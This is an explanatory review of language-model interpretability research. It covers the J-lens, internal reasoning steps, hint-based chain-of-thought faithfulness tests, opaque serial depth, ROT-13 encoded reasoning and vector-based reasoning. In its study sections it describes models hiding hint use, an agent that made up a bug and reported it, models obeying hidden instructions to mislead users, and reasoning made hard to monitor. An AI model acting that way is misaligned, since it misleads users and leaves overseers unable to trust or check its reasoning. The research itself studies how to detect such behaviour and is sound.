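One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the model answered 6.

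They repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, which require an unstated intermediate fact to reach the answer, and chose each replacement at random from the same category. After the swap, Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%.

Swapping the intermediate word ("spider" for "ant") took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer ("8" for "6"), by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This fits a model that first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. If the "spider" direction simply contained a little of "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same layers.

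The unwritten step can also be a decision rather than a fact. In another test, the model read that it had previously chosen A and that the outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then reply with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these two representations between the prompts reversed the model's choice in both. Nanda found this example particularly convincing and could think of no good alternative explanation.

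If the model uses such words in its reasoning, swapping one for another should change its answers to many different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" did change its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. The swap tended to fail when the original word was only weakly present in the activation. Either the model handles those concepts some other way, or its directions for them differ from the ones the J-lens assigns to their names.

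### Arithmetic in order

The clearest evidence of several steps in sequence comes from arithmetic, even though number words did badly in that test. Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 to "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" without writing any intermediate steps. At the final position, the first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the J-lens list about 71% of the way through the network. The second, 42, followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the last few layers.

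Gurnee and colleagues checked this order without using the J-lens. They averaged the model's activations over many prompts that shared an intermediate value, such as 21, and used the difference between two averages to replace one value with another at a single layer. Replacing 21 changed the answer at around 71% of the model's depth but had no effect earlier or later. Replacing 42 changed the answer at around 79%, and replacing 49 did so only near the end.

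Swapping these numbers inside Sonnet 4.5 shows that later layers calculate with them. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the probability of the answer 70 (63 + 7) rose sharply. When they replaced 21 with 63, the probability of 133 (63 × 2 + 7) rose instead. The same number led to different answers because different calculations remained. The model also seemed to have merged the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single idea, "doubled". Replacing that with "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7).

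The J-lens shows most of the intermediate results but not a full record of the working. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, and 21 appeared already computed, so the first addition must have taken place somewhere the J-lens cannot detect.

### The J-space and the rest of the activation

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so some mixture of J-lens directions can reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore restricted their J-space to activations formed by combining a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such mixture, and the remainder is the activation minus that mixture.

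The J-space part accounted for less than 10% of activation variance at every layer the researchers measured, but a component with little variance can still matter a great deal. To compare the two parts, they needed a representation of each unspoken concept that did not come from the J-lens. For each concept, such as China, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split the result into the two parts.

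| What they swapped, on 90 two-hop questions | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The J-space part held only about 10% to 15% of the concept's variance, yet it did as well as the J-lens directions. The remainder could still change answers in 28% of trials, but this effect mostly disappeared when the researchers kept the new concept from re-entering the J-space (last row). Later layers had apparently been recomputing the concept from the remainder and writing it back into the J-space, where the rest of the calculation used it. The same split appears when models report on concepts that researchers inject, which a later section covers.

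The J-lens selects directions for their effect on output, so finding that they are influential is partly circular. But it selects the "China" direction for making the model say "China", and the method does not require that direction to also change the answer to a question about the country's capital.

The model's weights provide separate evidence. In the middle layers, feed-forward blocks amplified J-lens directions about ten times as strongly as random ones, with no similar amplification of the directions that individual neurons write. This should help a result in the J-space reach many later components.

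Up to 25 directions can be active at once, but they may represent fewer separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the J-lens lists at any one time, and only one or two at any single layer. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including animals the model had not yet read, so it was evidently representing the category. After the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

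The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, the theory that information becomes conscious in the brain when a shared system makes it available to many specialised processes. Two neuroscientists who developed a leading version of the theory welcomed the result in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. They also pointed to differences, including that the model lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and the swap results do not depend on the comparison with the brain.

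### What bypasses the J-space

Much of a model's behavior stays the same when researchers change its J-space. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and "Victor Hugo" instead of "Gabriel García Márquez" when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

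"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists in all of these tasks, including those the swap did not affect. As with probes, only the intervention showed in which tasks the model was using what the lens detected.

To continue text with lines of fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters each line holds. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists, and a swap that would have turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared in the lists, the model answered 46, and the swap changed its answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the model answered F, and the swap changed its answer to S, so the count was in the J-space even though the model never wrote a number.

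Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that bypass the J-space as automatic. They concede that they cannot predict which tasks these will be, and suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that survive the intervention. Under that definition, the label would summarize the results without explaining them.

To see which abilities depend on the J-space in general, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They spared the words that the model was about to output, since removing those would obviously damage the answer. The heaviest version, which covered the most layers, cut accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text it changed the model's predictions far less. The effect on other tasks varied:

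| Almost unaffected, even by heavy ablation | Reduced to well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | Trivia questions with free answers (TriviaQA) |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Summarising |
| Judging sentiment or grammar | Translation and writing sonnets |
| Picking the odd one out | Analogies, simple ciphers and two-hop questions |

Performance held up mostly on tasks that let the model choose or copy an answer, and fell on tasks that required it to produce one. The previous section described a similar gap in factual recall, where models could often recognise an answer they could not supply. However, the pattern may partly reflect the format of the tasks, because a damaged model has many chances to go wrong in a long answer but only one in a multiple-choice question.

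Mathematics avoids part of this problem, because the researchers could give the same problems in two ways. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, ablation did much less harm when the model gave a longer answer that included its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues infer that written steps take over the storage of intermediate results. A model without room to write is therefore likely to do more of its reasoning internally. However, the result does not show that written steps report everything the model computes, which is the subject of the next section.

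### Telling a model not to think of something

Like people, models can to some extent hold one thing in mind while doing another. Gurnee and colleagues compared different instructions in the set-up where Claude worked out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. When the model was told to concentrate on a topic, the topic appeared in the J-space on a substantial share of trials, but for categories and sums, it appeared almost as often when the prompt merely mentioned it. Telling the model not to think about the topic had about the same effect as mentioning it. Calling the topic irrelevant to the task made it appear less often, though still more often than when the prompt left it out.

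Telling a model to imagine something seems to change its J-space and little else. When the model was asked to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" ranked much higher in its J-lens list. But a probe that distinguished real Python from JavaScript, with its J-space component removed, gave almost the same reading as it did without the instruction, so the model had not come to represent the code itself as Python.

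Psychologists use the term "white bear effect" for people's tendency to keep thinking about something they are trying not to think about. The name comes from an experiment in which people were told not to think of a white bear. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for this effect in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They told the models to avoid concepts from 17 categories and discarded every answer that mentioned the forbidden concept. For the remaining answers, they used linear probes to check whether the activations still contained the concept.

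When a prompt forbade a concept, the probe's estimate that the concept was present in Llama-3.1-8B was higher than for prompts that left the concept out. The difference reached 0.63 when the researchers averaged activations over all positions, but one of those positions is the forbidden word itself, which makes the figure less surprising. At the last position alone, the difference peaked at 0.28 in layer 3 and shrank in later layers. It also appeared when the instruction described the concept without naming it, although a good description would evoke the concept too.

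Comparison with prompts that simply mention the concept is a better test of the claim that forbidding a thought strengthens it. Averaged over positions, forbidden concepts were represented nearly as strongly as mentioned ones, but at the last position they faded while mentioned ones stayed strong. Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, attention to the concept's tokens was slightly lower overall when the concept was forbidden, though some attention heads attended to them more. The evidence therefore supports the claim that forbidden concepts persist more than the claim that forbidding strengthens them. Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that forbidden concepts measurably affected the models' answers even when the models avoided the words.

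A model may need to represent a concept to avoid it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name a country the sentence was not about. Removing the "France" direction in the earlier part of the J-space's layers made the model about five times as likely to name France by mistake. With the direction removed, the model could still name France when asked which country the sentence described. If models avoid topics in this way, a forbidden word in the activations could mean that the instruction is working.

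When Gurnee and colleagues told a model trained as an assistant not to think about a named thing, "damn" appeared near the top of the J-lens list in 82% of trials and a word beginning with "fail" in 93%. In the base model, the figures were 30% and 17%. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the thing. The researchers tentatively interpret these words in the J-space as a trace of the model monitoring itself, but they have not shown that the words appear because the model failed to avoid the thought rather than because of the instruction itself.

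### Training what a model would say if asked

If a model reasons with words it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does without interruption. Gurnee and colleagues based a method called counterfactual reflection training on this prediction and tried it on Haiku 4.5.

The researchers took ten thousand tasks, let the model work on each, stopped it at a random point and added a question, such as what the most honest next step would be. To produce a good answer, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones. They then trained the model to write that answer from the task and the question alone. Training never rewarded honest behavior in the tasks, and the later tests never asked the model to reflect.

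One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug, made one up by editing the code, and now had to report its progress. Another model graded the reports from 0 for an open admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real. A second test gave the model 100 professional roles with hidden instructions to mislead the user. Lower scores are better in both:

| | Before training | After training | After training, with ethics words removed |
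|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space while the model read the test prompts. Removing the directions for 176 such words undid most of the improvement on the first test. The untrained model's score stayed at 0.25 after the same removal, so the removal does not seem to make models dishonest in general. The second test is harder to interpret, because removing 63 words also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48.

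Nanda liked the experiment but thought it was weak evidence for the J-space in particular, because several theories of how language models work could have suggested the same experiment. Training on thousands of thoughtful passages about honesty might well make a model more honest whatever form its reasoning takes. The result of the removal test is harder to explain without the J-space, at least for the made-up bugs, though removing the direction for "honestly" might also make a model less able to write a confession.

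### Limits, doubts and replications

The J-lens can identify only concepts whose names are a single token. In a test scenario involving blackmail, it showed "black", and a reader had to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that handles words of any number of tokens by averaging activations from just before a model would write the word. They used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven inside a model, which changed the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the extension sometimes shows the final answer instead of an intermediate step.

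The lens also does not show how the words in a list fit together, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could be parts of one thought or of several. The researchers cannot make sense of some lists, and they do not know whether the meaningless lists in the first third of the network reflect the model or a failure of the lens. They also do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, a summary of the criticism, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel considers the J-space trivial as a theory of consciousness because Anthropic dropped most of what a global workspace requires beyond the ability to report. He also objects that the older logit lens already finds much of the same structure, and that the researchers drew the boundaries of their special layers after seeing the data.

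The first objection does not affect the findings about reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues concede the second in part, but in their two-hop tests, removing a J-lens direction disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's direction for the same word. On the third, they admit they placed the upper boundary by judgment, but the lower one has some independent support from a measurement that did not use the J-lens. When they fed the model blends of two country names, the activations in early layers tracked the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the J-space becomes active, the activations settled near one country or the other.

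The most serious doubt about the two-hop results is that a model might reach "Paris" without first identifying France, by adding a general sense of Frenchness to the idea of a capital city. Swapping "France" for "China" would then work because it changes part of the answer rather than an intermediate step. Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because swapping the intermediate word took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer.

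But Nanda's team did not see that pattern in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. In their replication, which is included in Dehaene and colleagues' collection, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. The arithmetic test also failed, which Nanda attributes to a possible mistake or a weaker model. Tests with foreign languages and misspelled words succeeded, and instructions to hold something in mind had a moderate effect. Until someone repeats the two-hop and arithmetic results on an open model, the strongest evidence for unwritten steps will come from Anthropic's experiments with its own models.

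The calculation is easy to repeat. Nanda's team averaged over only 25 prompts, and *JLence*, an independent reimplementation for small Qwen and Gemma models, matched a direct numerical estimate of the Jacobian to within 1% or 2%. That match confirms the method's arithmetic but doesn't show what the model does with the words the lens finds. The lens has a mixed record as a detector. In a comment on Nanda's review, a reader described using it to detect hints that Qwen2.5-7B had followed without saying so. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a classifier that only counted words, which was a smaller lead than the reader had required in advance.

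Nanda's team also found that when Qwen read ambiguous sentences, the J-lens lists included Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. One of the sentences was "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen normally recognised the pun, but steering against these tokens made it more likely to miss the pun and praise the egg's nutritional value. If this holds up, the J-lens can sometimes show what a model is about to work out, as well as the results. The finding is preliminary because the researchers chose the prompts by hand, and simply removing the tokens' directions had little effect.

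### Planning, or a predictable future?

A probe that predicts what a model will write later may be detecting a plan, or it may be detecting something in the text so far that makes the continuation predictable. If a story has just described a funeral, activations that encode "funeral" will help predict grief in the next scene, even if the model has not planned any of that scene.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tried to separate the two. They had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 long stories. Another language model marked the 23,355 main events and labelled each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. Linear probes predicted the labels of later events from the writing model's activations at the end of each event.

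The probes beat the base rate for at least the next four events in every model. The researchers then trained two classifiers of the same kind on text embeddings, vectors that a separate model computed from the story so far. For the next event, the probes still did better, by 0.04 to 0.09 in average precision, a measure of ranking accuracy on which 1 is perfect. From the second event on, they did not significantly outperform both text classifiers. The probes' success on those later events may therefore reflect only what a careful reader could infer from the story so far.

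Even the advantage for the next event does not show that the model has a plan, because the model might not use the information. Jung and colleagues steered OLMo-3.1-32B along the probe's direction for events between characters. Strong steering raised or lowered the share of such events as intended, but made the stories somewhat worse. The same method failed to control Gemma, even though its next events were about as easy to decode as OLMo's.

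This kind of steering can also make a topic more likely everywhere without changing any plan. For stronger evidence, Jung and colleagues cite a standard from Hanna and Ameisen (2026), which requires an internal state to affect both the future target and the words that prepare for it. An internal state that only made the word "light" more likely would meet the first condition but not the second.

Rhyming meets both conditions. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" when the model was at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced that representation with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme from "coming" to "morning", which the model had to write first and which would have made little sense before "fight".

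This is good evidence that some Claude models plan a rhyme several words ahead, but other models may not. The poetry test was among those that failed when Nanda's team tried it on Qwen. Jung and colleagues also cite Ma and Rui (2026), who found that the effect of changing a future rhyme depended on the model and on where in the text they intervened.

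## Is the written chain of thought a record of the computation?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If we treat that text as a record of the computation, we assume both that it states what caused the answer and that the model needed to write it to reach the answer. Either can be true without the other. A model may need to write out the steps to multiply two long numbers, yet leave out that it rounded the result because the user seemed to want a round figure. It may also truthfully write that Paris is the capital of France and then answer "Paris", when it would have given the same answer without writing anything first.

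*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. A standard transformer always has both, because attention can draw on the prompt as well as the reasoning when the model writes its answer. Researchers have mostly investigated the second route by planting something in the prompt.

### The hint test

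The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with an added cue that points to another option, say C.
3. Keep the question if the answer changes to C, since the cue probably caused the change.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

The model's faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers whose reasoning mentions the cue. One cue in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) is the sentence "A Stanford professor really thinks that the answer is C." Others put the answer in the question's metadata or in what looks like code for grading the response. For the first cue, any reference to a professor or an academic authority counts as an acknowledgment. This standard is lenient, because a passing mention of the professor counts even if the reasoning doesn't state that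 the professor's opinion decided the answer.

Chance also affects the rate, because sampling is random and some answers would change even without the cue. If 200 answers switch to C and 100 of them mention the cue, the rate is 50%. But if 20 of the other 100 would have switched anyway, the cue changed only 180 answers, and the rate among those is 100/180, or 56%.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as a user's suggested answer could lower models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, while the models' written explanations rarely mentioned the cues. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test with six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites both studies as evidence that models frequently answer from a hint without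 mentioning it.

These results come from comparing outputs, but some evidence also comes from inside a model. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the study that traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's features found cases where the model made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given. The fabrication was visible in the traced features but not in the text.

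### What more recent models disclose

*Lie to Me* (2026) ran the hint test on 12 reasoning models. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where the hint influenced the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Differences in the hints, the questions, the grading or the version of the model could all explain the gap, so the two figures don't show a trend. Grading alone can move the rate by about ten points. Replacing the main judge, a Claude Sonnet model, with a two-stage method raised GPT-OSS-120B's rate from 84.9% to 94.7% and lowered OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's from 81.0% to 71.9%.

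A model working as an agent also picks up cues from the emails and files it opens. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 15 open-weight models disclose such cues. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue revealed whether the user was liberal or conservative. The researchers put the same text in either the user's message or a tool result. The text either summarised the user's preference or left the model to infer it, for instance from the user's emails.

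They also raised the bar. To count as disclosure, the reasoning had to state an intention to fit the answer to the preference. If F is the share of answers that follow the cue, and V is the share of those whose reasoning states this intention, the share that follow the cue silently is

U = F × (1 − V).

For example, if F = 0.5 and V = 0.6, then U = 0.2, so a fifth of the answers follow the cue with no mention of it.

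V was lower for all 15 models when the cue came through a tool than when it came from the user. The difference ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. V was also lower when the model had to infer the preference. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between user and tool cues for only seven models.

Some of the silent answers may not have been influenced by the cue. Each scenario had cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cue could still match it about half the time, and F was between 0.43 and 0.58 in every condition. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without any cue. But if cues from tools have less influence, more of the matches will be coincidences, and there is no reason for the chain of thought to mention a cue that had no effect.

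A cue's influence can be detected in activations even when the text omits it. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. The probes did as well before the model had written any reasoning as a language model did after reading all of it. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) used the J-lens to follow reasoning-related words across layers and through the text. On two benchmarks, its detector identified unfaithful reasoning better than every method it was compared with.

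### How early the answer is readable

If the activations already reflect the hint before the reasoning starts, they may reflect the answer too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off chains of thought at various points and tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways. The first used a probe that combined the activations at all positions so far, because probes on a single position did little better than chance. The second made the model answer immediately. In the third, another language model read the partial text and reported which answer, if any, the text had indicated.

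The results depended on how hard the questions were. On MMLU-Redux, multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the first two methods predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions, all three methods predicted it poorly at first and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe and the text reader improved. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

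On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability above 90% from the start, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. Stopping the model once the probe reached 95% confidence would have cut token use on MMLU-Redux by 68% while keeping 97% of the accuracy.

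The experiment shows that the later text contributed little to the answer. It did not test for pretence, which the word "performative" suggests. The text reader was told to report only what the text indicated, while a person who knew the term could have predicted B from the question alone. An early readable answer to an easy question may therefore show little more than that the question is easy.

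Some of the hesitation in the text was genuine. In 215 of 522 chains of thought on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Those chains contained less than half as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals per step as the others. However, the researchers found that changes of mind in the text did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's confidence.

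### The final answer or the next word?

A model that weighs several options in its written reasoning has to name them, and just before it writes an option's name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. A probe trained to find the model's final answer might therefore be detecting the next word instead. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this by training two probes on the same activations, one to predict the next option named and the other to predict the final answer.

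They used an artificial reasoning task and took correct solutions in which the model named a wrong option before the right one. The probes read the activation just before that wrong option. The figures in brackets show what guessing would achieve:

| | Next option named | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy rose from 18% at sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion to 86% at one token before.

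Han and colleagues then replaced the activation before one option with the activation before another. The model named the second option next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing. The experiment was exploratory, but it suggests that which option the model mentions next can change without affecting its final answer.

The pattern reversed for Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option mentioned beat its baseline by 23. The final-answer probe was well above its baseline even before the reasoning had referred to any option. When the model was going to answer wrongly, this probe usually predicted the wrong answer, so it was tracking the model's choice and not simply finding the correct option. The two experiments used different models,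 tasks, probes and positions, and Han and colleagues could not determine which of these differences caused the reversal.

Claims of early commitment are therefore weaker, because a probe that seems to find the answer may be detecting the next word instead. This problem affects Boppana and colleagues' findings on MMLU-Redux less than most, because their second method made the model answer and used no probe, and the Qwen3-8B result points the same way on similar questions. But even a correct reading of the final answer may show a leaning that could still change. In one of their examples, a question about Python, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90%. The model then took into account that the question specified Python 3 and corrected itself.

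### Why long problems reach the page

The best argument for taking written reasoning seriously comes from the architecture. In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and across to later positions, but it can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the output token, which becomes the next input. Claude Opus 4.5 could fit a three-step sum into one pass through its layers, as the previous section described, but a long enough series of dependent steps will not fit, so the model has to put an intermediate result into a token.

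In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument quantitative. They defined opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of simple operations a model can perform between one readable point, such as a token, and the next. Each operation takes at most two inputs. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums added together. Adding *n* numbers has a depth of about log₂ *n*. They calculated upper limits on this depth of 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the largest.

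Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer, using a slightly different set of operations:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, *d* is the length of an activation, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers, activations of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. Writing more text hardly changes the depth, because the formula uses only the logarithm of S.

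Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time, including certain kinds of planning, cannot be solved at low depth. But these results describe what happens as problems grow, and do not show which everyday tasks need more sequential steps than a particular model can perform. A model can also do a good deal of unwritten work in a few thousand sequential operations.

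Experiments show that models often need the text they write. On Han and colleagues' artificial task, Llama-3.1-8B scored 18%, no better than chance, when it answered directly and 51% when it reasoned first. Reasoning first also raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on a set of logic puzzles from 58% to 85%. Writing out steps protected models' performance in mathematics when J-space directions were removed, and it helped models recall facts. The text can also reveal mistakes, since the simple text features that Subhnil and colleagues tried were almost as good as their probe at detecting them.

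This is compatible with the poor results on hint tests. A model can copy an answer from a hint without a long calculation, so it does not have to write that step down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes similar work, in which answers depended more on the written reasoning when problems required more computation.

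According to the architectural argument, some information must pass through the tokens, but people may not be able to read it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a separate reason to expect that they can. Models learn to write by imitating human text, so they should use words roughly as people do. They add that training models to get correct answers creates a different incentive, and that scaling up this training could weaken the expectation.

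### Tokens without a readable meaning

Text can help a model compute even when it contains no information about the problem. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial problems, such as determining whether any three items in a list add up to zero. When the models wrote a row of dots before answering, they solved problems that they could not solve when answering immediately. They learned to use the dots only with specially designed training examples. Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute, and later positions can use the results through attention. Repeating "Let me think." similarly helped Gemini-2.5-Flash recall facts.

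Identical filler tokens let the model do more work in parallel, but they do not lengthen the chain of dependent steps. This follows from the depth argument, because identical tokens cannot carry an intermediate result back to the first layer.

Encoded text doesn't have this limit, because its tokens do carry results. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to answer in English but reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". They asked it 50 questions that required identifying a person and then a state, such as one about the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. The encoded reasoning named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time.

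The logit lens recovered much of this reasoning without the key. In the later middle layers, its top token was often the English translation of the word that the model was about to finish in cipher. Fang and Marks collected these tokens, had a small language model turn them into readable paragraphs, and had a larger one compare the paragraphs with the true reasoning. The reconstructions scored well above unrelated transcripts, especially when they kept only the tokens that the lens scored highly.

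The test was easy for the lens because Fang and Marks had made the training text by converting the model's own English reasoning letter by letter. This probably left the model's English representations in place and added a translation step near the end. A code that emerged while a model learned to get correct answers might not correspond to English word by word.

Few signs of such codes have appeared so far. Fang and Marks mention reports that GPT-5 used ordinary words such as "marinade" in its reasoning for no clear reason. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and, in its safety overview of the model, reported no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text.

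### Reasoning in vectors

Some architectures let a model continue its computation without passing through tokens. In Coconut, a method Meta researchers published in 2024, the model uses its final vector directly as the input at the next position instead of choosing a token. After several of these steps, it can return to writing text. Each step passes on thousands of numbers, whereas a token would convey at most about 17 bits. The opaque depth also grows with every step. For the 32-layer model above, 100 vector steps would raise it from 2,624 to about 262,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that tools such as the logit lens might still make these vectors readable.

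Recurrent-depth models, also known as looped transformers, run the same group of layers several times in each forward pass, which still ends in a token. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once, so a looped model need not be deeper than an ordinary one. But its developer can add loops without adding weights. A third design, the full-bandwidth transformer of 2026, writes ordinary text while also passing a vector from one position to the next. A long chain of computation can therefore run alongside readable text without appearing in it.

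At least one leading model appears to use looping. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported that GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the technique applies to only part of the model, and that OpenAI said it had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that, even within that limit, Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. They discuss a move to Coconut-style reasoning by leading companies only as a possibility.

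Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models, but it is unclear whether looping is the cause. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth could be a significant factor. Raschka (2026) disagrees, arguing in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (as translated by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻) that Astra writes less because a better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

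## Can internal states be put into words?

If more of a model's reasoning stays in vectors, people who want to follow it will need to turn those vectors into words. The logit lens and the J-lens produce only lists of single tokens. Researchers have tried to get whole sentences by training another model to describe an activation and by asking the model about its own state.

### From word lists to trained decoders

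*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes Patchscopes, a 2024 method that normally needs no training. A researcher takes an activation from one run of a model and inserts it into a second run, whose prompt might read "The name of the city is". The model then completes the sentence using the inserted activation. If the two runs use different models, the researcher must first fit a linear map between their activations.

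LatentQA, also from 2024, trains a decoder model to answer questions about a target model's activations. This requires questions with known answers, which researchers get by giving the target model an instruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an assistant to work a logical paradox about quantum mechanics into its next response. The decoder receives only activations from the conversation and learns to answer that the assistant engages the user with such paradoxes. This training can cover only facts that researchers already know how to establish.

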